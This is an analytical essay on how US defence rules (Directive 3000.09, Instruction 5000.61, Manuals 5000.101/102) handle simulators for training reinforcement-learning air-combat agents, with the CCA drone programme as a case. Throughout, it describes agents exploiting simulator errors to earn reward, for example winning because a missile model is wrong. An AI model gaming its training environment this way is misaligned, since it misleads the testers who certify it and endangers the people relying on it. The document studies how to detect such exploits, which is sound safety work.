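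Accreditation for testing with human pilots is therefore not evidence that a simulator is fit for training AI. It may not even be enough for training humans, who can also learn a simulator's quirks. However, pilots know roughly how a real radar behaves, and their instructors would object if they exploited those quirks.

Developers may never want to train agents in the JSE. It has to run in real time when pilots are in the cockpits, and at that speed one of the Brazilian training runs would take about 29 days. They would more likely train an agent in a faster simulator and use the JSE for a final test. This is safer because the agent can't have learned to exploit errors found only in the JSE, but the test would still miss any fault that both simulators share.

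### Using agents to find the errors

A natural reply is that agents could help to validate the simulator. Engineers could train them to win in it, pick out any behaviour that no pilot has shown, and check whether the simulator is right about those situations. DARPA's Gamebreaker programme applied a similar idea to the balance of games. Engineers could also look for trouble directly by training an agent to maximise

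$$\left|J_1(\pi) - J_2(\pi)\right|$$

where $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ are the win rates of the policy $\pi$ with two different models of the same missile. The agent would then seek out the tactics for which the choice of model matters most.

This would extend validation well beyond what pilots happen to do, and it could work very well for the F-35's own behaviour. If an agent keeps winning with a strange turn, a test pilot may be able to fly that turn over an instrumented range, and engineers can add the result to the validation data. The method is less useful for enemy weapons, because no test flight can show which of two missile models is right.

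It is also hard to know when to stop searching for exploits, because some appear only late in training, as box surfing did in hide-and-seek. Every correction changes the simulator, so engineers have to repeat some of the validation. A process that takes more than two years for one software update would have to become much faster to support many rounds of correction and revalidation.

Approving the simulator to test one finished agent would be easier than approving it for training. Once the policy is fixed, engineers can run the agent thousands of times, record the distances, speeds and angles it reaches, and compare them with the conditions in the flight data. Where the agent goes beyond those conditions, they can fly more tests or forbid the manoeuvre. They can't list the conditions an agent will reach before training it, because nobody yet knows what it will learn to do.

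## US rules for testing AI-enabled weapons

The Pentagon's manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled weapons excludes reinforcement learning, the method that produced most of the agents described so far. Other rules cover the weapons that contain such agents and some of the simulators used to train the agents. None of these rules clearly requires anyone to search for simulator exploits.

Four Department of Defense documents matter most. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons with autonomous functions. Instruction 5000.61, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), covers simulators in general. The other two are manuals from the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, that took effect on 9 December 2024. One of them, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024),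 is Manual 5000.102 and covers simulators that replace live operational tests. Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

| Document | Does it cover training simulators? | Does it require a search for exploits? | Does it require live trials after retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Not directly | No, but it requires analysis of emergent behaviour | Only if officials decide that the change needs them |
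| Instruction 5000.61 | Probably, if the Pentagon or its contractors use them on its behalf | No | No |
| Manual 5000.102 | Only if they also produce official test results | No | No |
| Manual 5000.101 | Not for reinforcement learning | Not for reinforcement learning | Not for reinforcement learning |

The directive was probably still in force in July 2026, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for an update to the Pentagon's definitions. It is less clear whether the Pentagon has amended the other three documents since 2024.

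### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Directive 3000.09 took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, but semi-autonomous weapons don't. A weapon remains semi-autonomous even if software tracks the targets, ranks them and decides when to fire, as long as the operator controls which targets it engages. A learned policy could therefore fly every manoeuvre and time every shot without triggering the senior review, even though it would exploit a faulty missile model through these decisions.

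The directive's testing requirements apply to both kinds of weapon. Tests must be realistic, include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", and provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work against adversaries who adapt. Scharre (2023) noted that the earlier version had used "ensure", which is stricter. The softer wording is arguably more accurate for a learned policy, because no practical amount of testing could guarantee how it will behave against an enemy it has never faced.

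Analysing emergent behaviour is also less demanding than searching for exploits. Testers could comply by explaining any odd behaviour that appeared in their planned tests, but an exploit may not look odd. In the earlier missile example, an agent that turned away 41 kilometres from the launch point would have seemed prudent.

The directive mentions simulation only as a tool for testing. One of the ethical principles it adopts for AI calls for "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources" and design procedures. A simulator is the main source of data in reinforcement learning, so officials could use this principle to demand evidence about the simulator, but nothing specifically requires them to.

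After a weapon's initial operational test, any change must go through appropriate testing "to ensure that critical safety features have not been degraded". Testers should use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. If the change creates new operating states, DOT&E can order extra tests of those states. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

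These triggers suit conventional software, which might have separate modes for searching, tracking and attacking. Retraining a neural network can change how a weapon behaves in combat while leaving every mode in place. The directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram autonomy algorithms with new data, so a programme has to show that it can retrain a network quickly, but not that it will flight-test the retrained network.

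### Which simulators need approval

Instruction 5000.61, which took effect on 17 September 2024, has the widest scope. It applies to simulations that Pentagon organisations, or others acting for them, develop or use to support "processes, products, or procedures". These simulations must be verified and validated "throughout their life cycles" and "accredited for a specific intended use".

On a plain reading, this covers a simulator in which the Air Force trains an agent, and training would be a different intended use from testing. It is less clear whether this covers a company's own simulator if the company trains an agent in it and sells only the finished policy. The instruction's examples of intended uses include fielding decisions and trade-off studies, but not training an AI. The instruction also lets organisations adjust the amount of checking to the risk, so an official who sees a training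 simulator as only a development tool could require very little checking.

Simulated foreign forces are the hardest models to check, and the Defense Intelligence Agency is the final authority for validating them, including their capabilities. This is sensible because an intelligence agency is more likely than a software developer to know how an enemy missile performs. But the agency has to guess at what nobody knows, and an AI agent may find the one launch angle for which the missile's simulated performance is a guess.

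Manual 5000.102 is stricter but narrower. It covers simulators that produce official test results "in lieu of required live data", as the F-35's Joint Simulation Environment did. Its most useful rule for learned simulators forbids validating a simulator with data "used to create, fit, or train it". Swift's designers, for example, fitted their simulator's corrections to 50 seconds of drone flight. Under this rule, they would have needed other flights to validate the corrected simulator.

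Validation plans must state the conditions they cover, how much of that range has live data, and any omissions that could significantly affect the results. Where live data don't exist, testers can use sensitivity analysis, more detailed models or expert review, but the lack of data may prevent accreditation. The manual also requires estimates of random errors as well as constant ones, which running more simulated fights can't average out.

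The manual recommends methods that spread test points across the range of conditions, which works well for measuring general accuracy but poorly for finding exploits. Suppose a fault appears only when six variables, such as altitude, speed and bank angle, each fall within one particular tenth of their range. The faulty region is then a millionth of the space, and 1,000 random test points have about a 0.1% chance of hitting it. An agent whose reward rises gradually as it approaches the region could find it far more easily. The manual would allow testers to train an agent to search for exploits, but it doesn't require them to.

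### A manual that leaves out reinforcement learning

Manual 5000.101 states that it "does not apply to reinforcement learning", generative AI or other advanced types of AI, and that it will change once test procedures for them mature. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, such as photographs marked "tank" or "truck".

The exclusion makes sense because the manual's main safeguard doesn't fit reinforcement learning. Testers must withhold from the developers a set of data that includes unfamiliar examples. A program that has only memorised its training photographs will do badly on this set. A reinforcement-learning agent has no fixed set of examples to divide this way, because its actions determine which situations the simulator produces.

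The nearest equivalent would be a second simulator that the developers can't use for training, like those roboticists have used to filter out exploits. Its missile data would have to come from a different source.

Several of the manual's other provisions would also be worth extending. Contracts should give testers access to the developers' models, training data and training methods. Test plans must state when and how often developers train the models and what testing is required afterwards. The manual states that training twice on the same data can produce two different models, which is a good reason not to treat a retrained policy as a minor update.

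The manual also mentions differential testing, which compares similar programs and treats disagreement between them as a sign of a fault, and fuzz testing, which feeds a program random and unexpected inputs. Both could help to expose exploits, but the manual offers them only as examples. Its instructions on validating simulated environments focus on how faithfully the simulator represents the American system and "environmental considerations", but don't mention enemy weapons.

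The Department of Defense's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025) goes further than earlier advice. It covers the developmental testing of autonomous systems, the engineering tests that come before operational ones. It recommends run-time assurance, continuous testing and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Adversarial testing is the closest these documents come to recommending a search for exploits, but a guidebook of best practices is easier to ignore than a directive.

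### Retraining after a simulator patch

Suppose a learned air-combat policy has passed its tests, and engineers then discover that the simulator overstated an enemy missile's drag by 20%. They patch the simulator and retrain the policy. The rules don't discuss this case, but their wording and logic suggest roughly the following result.

| Evidence | What to do after the patch |
|---|---|
| Flight recordings of the real aircraft | Reuse them, since the aircraft has not changed |
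| Validation of the simulated aircraft | Reuse it if the patch left that part alone, and extend it if the new policy flies outside the recorded conditions |
| Validation of the missile model | Renew it, with data that the engineers did not use to make the patch |
| Accreditation of the simulator | Renew it for the new version |
| The policy's simulated win rates | Renew them all |
| Live trials of the policy's behaviour | Renew them at least for manoeuvres that the old policy did not use |
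| Tests of the separate safety monitor | Reuse them if the monitor has not changed, but add some flights with the new policy |
| Senior approval, if the weapon needed it | Reuse it unless the new algorithms "substantially differ" and fall outside what officials approved |

Before discarding the old policy, engineers should run it in the patched simulator and compare its win rates with the earlier ones to see whether it relied on the drag error. They will then know which habits to look for in its replacement. This test takes little effort, and none of the four documents specifically requires it.

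Accreditation is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Instruction 5000.61 requires records to identify the simulator's version, but it doesn't state that every new version cancels the old approval. A patch that corrects a cockpit display shouldn't require repeating accreditation in full, but a patch to missile drag should, because it can change which tactics win.

It is also hard to decide whether a retrained policy "substantially" differs from its predecessor. The code and training algorithm may be identical, and only the network's weights may have changed. Engineers could show both policies the same recorded situations and count how often they choose differently, but a small count can mislead. If the policies disagree on 1% of decisions at random and a five-minute fight contains 60 decisions, about 45% of fights will include at least one disagreement, and the rest of the fight may then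 unfold differently.

Live trials are the most expensive tests to repeat. To be 95% confident that an updated agent breaks a safety limit in fewer than 1% of runs, testers would need 299 runs without a violation. The Have Remy crews flew just over 100 test points in about half a dozen X-62A flights, so 299 runs would take about 18 flights at that rate. The same project sent updated agents to the aircraft within hours. No programme could fly 18 times after every such update, so most retesting will have to take place in simulation.

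More flights wouldn't test the patch, because the missile would still be simulated. Intelligence on the real missile is the most important evidence here.

### Fewer testers and a faster schedule

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff from 94 to 46, leaving 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The order also ended the office's contractor support. Hegseth argued in a memo that some of the office's work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons, and said the changes would save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut reckless and warned that it would weaken oversight of major weapons.

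The 2024 manuals require this office to approve the simulation strategy, review validation plans and independently analyse the results for the programmes it oversees. The office is also responsible for writing the missing procedures on reinforcement learning, and it now has about half as many staff as before.

The cut didn't end testing, because the military services have their own operational test agencies, which accredit simulators for operational tests. But those agencies belong to the services that want the weapons. DOT&E, rather than a service agency, published the count of the F-35's remaining faults.

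Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy set up seven priority projects, including Ender's Foundry, which is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation and the feedback between simulation and operations. Whether this reduces exploits will depend on what the feedback contains. New measurements from real flights and missiles would correct errors sooner, but faster computing alone would give agents more practice at exploiting the remaining errors. The strategy also treats testing and certification as possible obstacles to fielding AI, and ranks moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment. In June, President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

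Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, defended accepting "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk" to field aircraft sooner, Breaking Defense reported. In other words, it is better for a prototype to fail in testing than for a finished weapon to fail in a war.

This is a strong argument for flying uncrewed prototypes early, because those flights produce the live data that simulators need. It doesn't justify weakening independent testing. A crash is obvious without an independent office, but when an agent wins simulated fights because the simulator has a missile's range wrong, there is no obvious sign of the error, and the agent's developers have little incentive to look for one.

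### Drone wingmen and the crash of April 2026

Helfrich was defending the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which is now the main practical test of these rules. The Air Force wants uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters and take directions from the fighters' pilots. The two aircraft are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) describes two layers of software on each aircraft. Flight autonomy, which includes the autopilot, handles the basics of flying. Mission autonomy, the "AI pilot", turns a human operator's basic directions into specific manoeuvres and passes them to the flight software. Shield AI, which also supplied agents for the X-62A, and Collins Aerospace were developing the AI pilots. The magazine doesn't report how the companies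 trained them.

On 12 February 2026, General Atomics announced a mission-autonomy flight test on the YFQ-42A, according to European Security & Defence. The company also flew a government-supplied autonomy kit on the MQ-20 Avenger, another of its jet drones.

On 6 April a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. In *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), General Atomics blamed "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026) reports that the fault came from a new autopilot the company had developed for the prototype. The company changed the software, and flights resumed in May after a joint review with the Air Force.

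Investigators therefore did trace a crash to a mismatch between the aircraft and what its software had calculated about it. Some invented numbers show why such a mismatch is dangerous. Suppose that a 3,000-kilogram aircraft has its centre of gravity 10 centimetres behind the point that its autopilot assumes. If the autopilot sets the controls for the assumed balance, the leftover torque is

$$3{,}000 \times 9.81 \times 0.1 \approx 2{,}900 \text{ newton-metres}$$

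If the aircraft's moment of inertia in pitch were 10,000 kilogram-square metres, its nose would rise about 8 degrees in the first second without correction. An autopilot can often correct such an error, but just after take-off the aircraft has little height or speed to spare.

The fault was in the autopilot rather than the AI pilot, and nothing suggests that it was a simulator exploit. No public account describes an agent earning reward from it. Simulated testing could still miss such a fault, because if the simulator had contained the same wrong weight and balance, the simulated aircraft would have flown normally. General Atomics has not said publicly whether its simulator contained the error.

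While the YFQ-42A was grounded, airmen from an experimental unit, rather than test pilots or engineers, flew Anduril's aircraft from Edwards Air Force Base to work out how to operate and maintain it. On 17 June, less than a month after the YFQ-42A resumed flying, the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build its first drone wingmen. *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* (Mehta and Marrow, 2026) reported that the software competition was still open. *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (Novelly, 2026) reported that six other companies will compete to develop the autonomy software.

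Choosing the aircraft before the software helps testing because every competitor can check its simulated aircraft against the same flight data. But each company's policy will need its own evidence about tactics. If the Air Force gives all of them the same missile models, agreement between their agents will be weak evidence that those models are right.

*YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported on 1 December that a YFQ-42A had also fired a real AIM-120 missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Firing a real missile can provide measurements for the simulator's model of that missile, which the X-62A's simulated shots could not. But because the target existed only in software, the test couldn't show how the missile would perform against a real aircraft trying to escape. The test also couldn't improve the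 model of an enemy's missile.

### Whether anyone can certify a learned pilot

Valpiani said in 2024 that there was no pathway for certifying a learned flight controller. The four documents still don't provide one, and Manual 5000.101 explicitly leaves reinforcement learning for later. The 2025 guidebook refers to "task-based certifications", which would presumably approve a system for a named task, such as intercepting a bomber, instead of for combat in general. That suits learned policies, because testers can concentrate on the situations involved in one task. The guidebook gives guidance on building up evidence, but a programme would still need someone with the authority to decide how much is enough.

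The two layers of software in the CCA may avoid the hardest part of the problem, which is certifying a neural network to move the control surfaces. If a conventional autopilot always flies the aircraft, engineers can certify it by established methods and restrict which commands it accepts from the AI pilot. This would protect the aircraft from dangerous flying but not from bad tactics, such as flying within reach of an enemy missile because the AI pilot had learned the wrong range for it.
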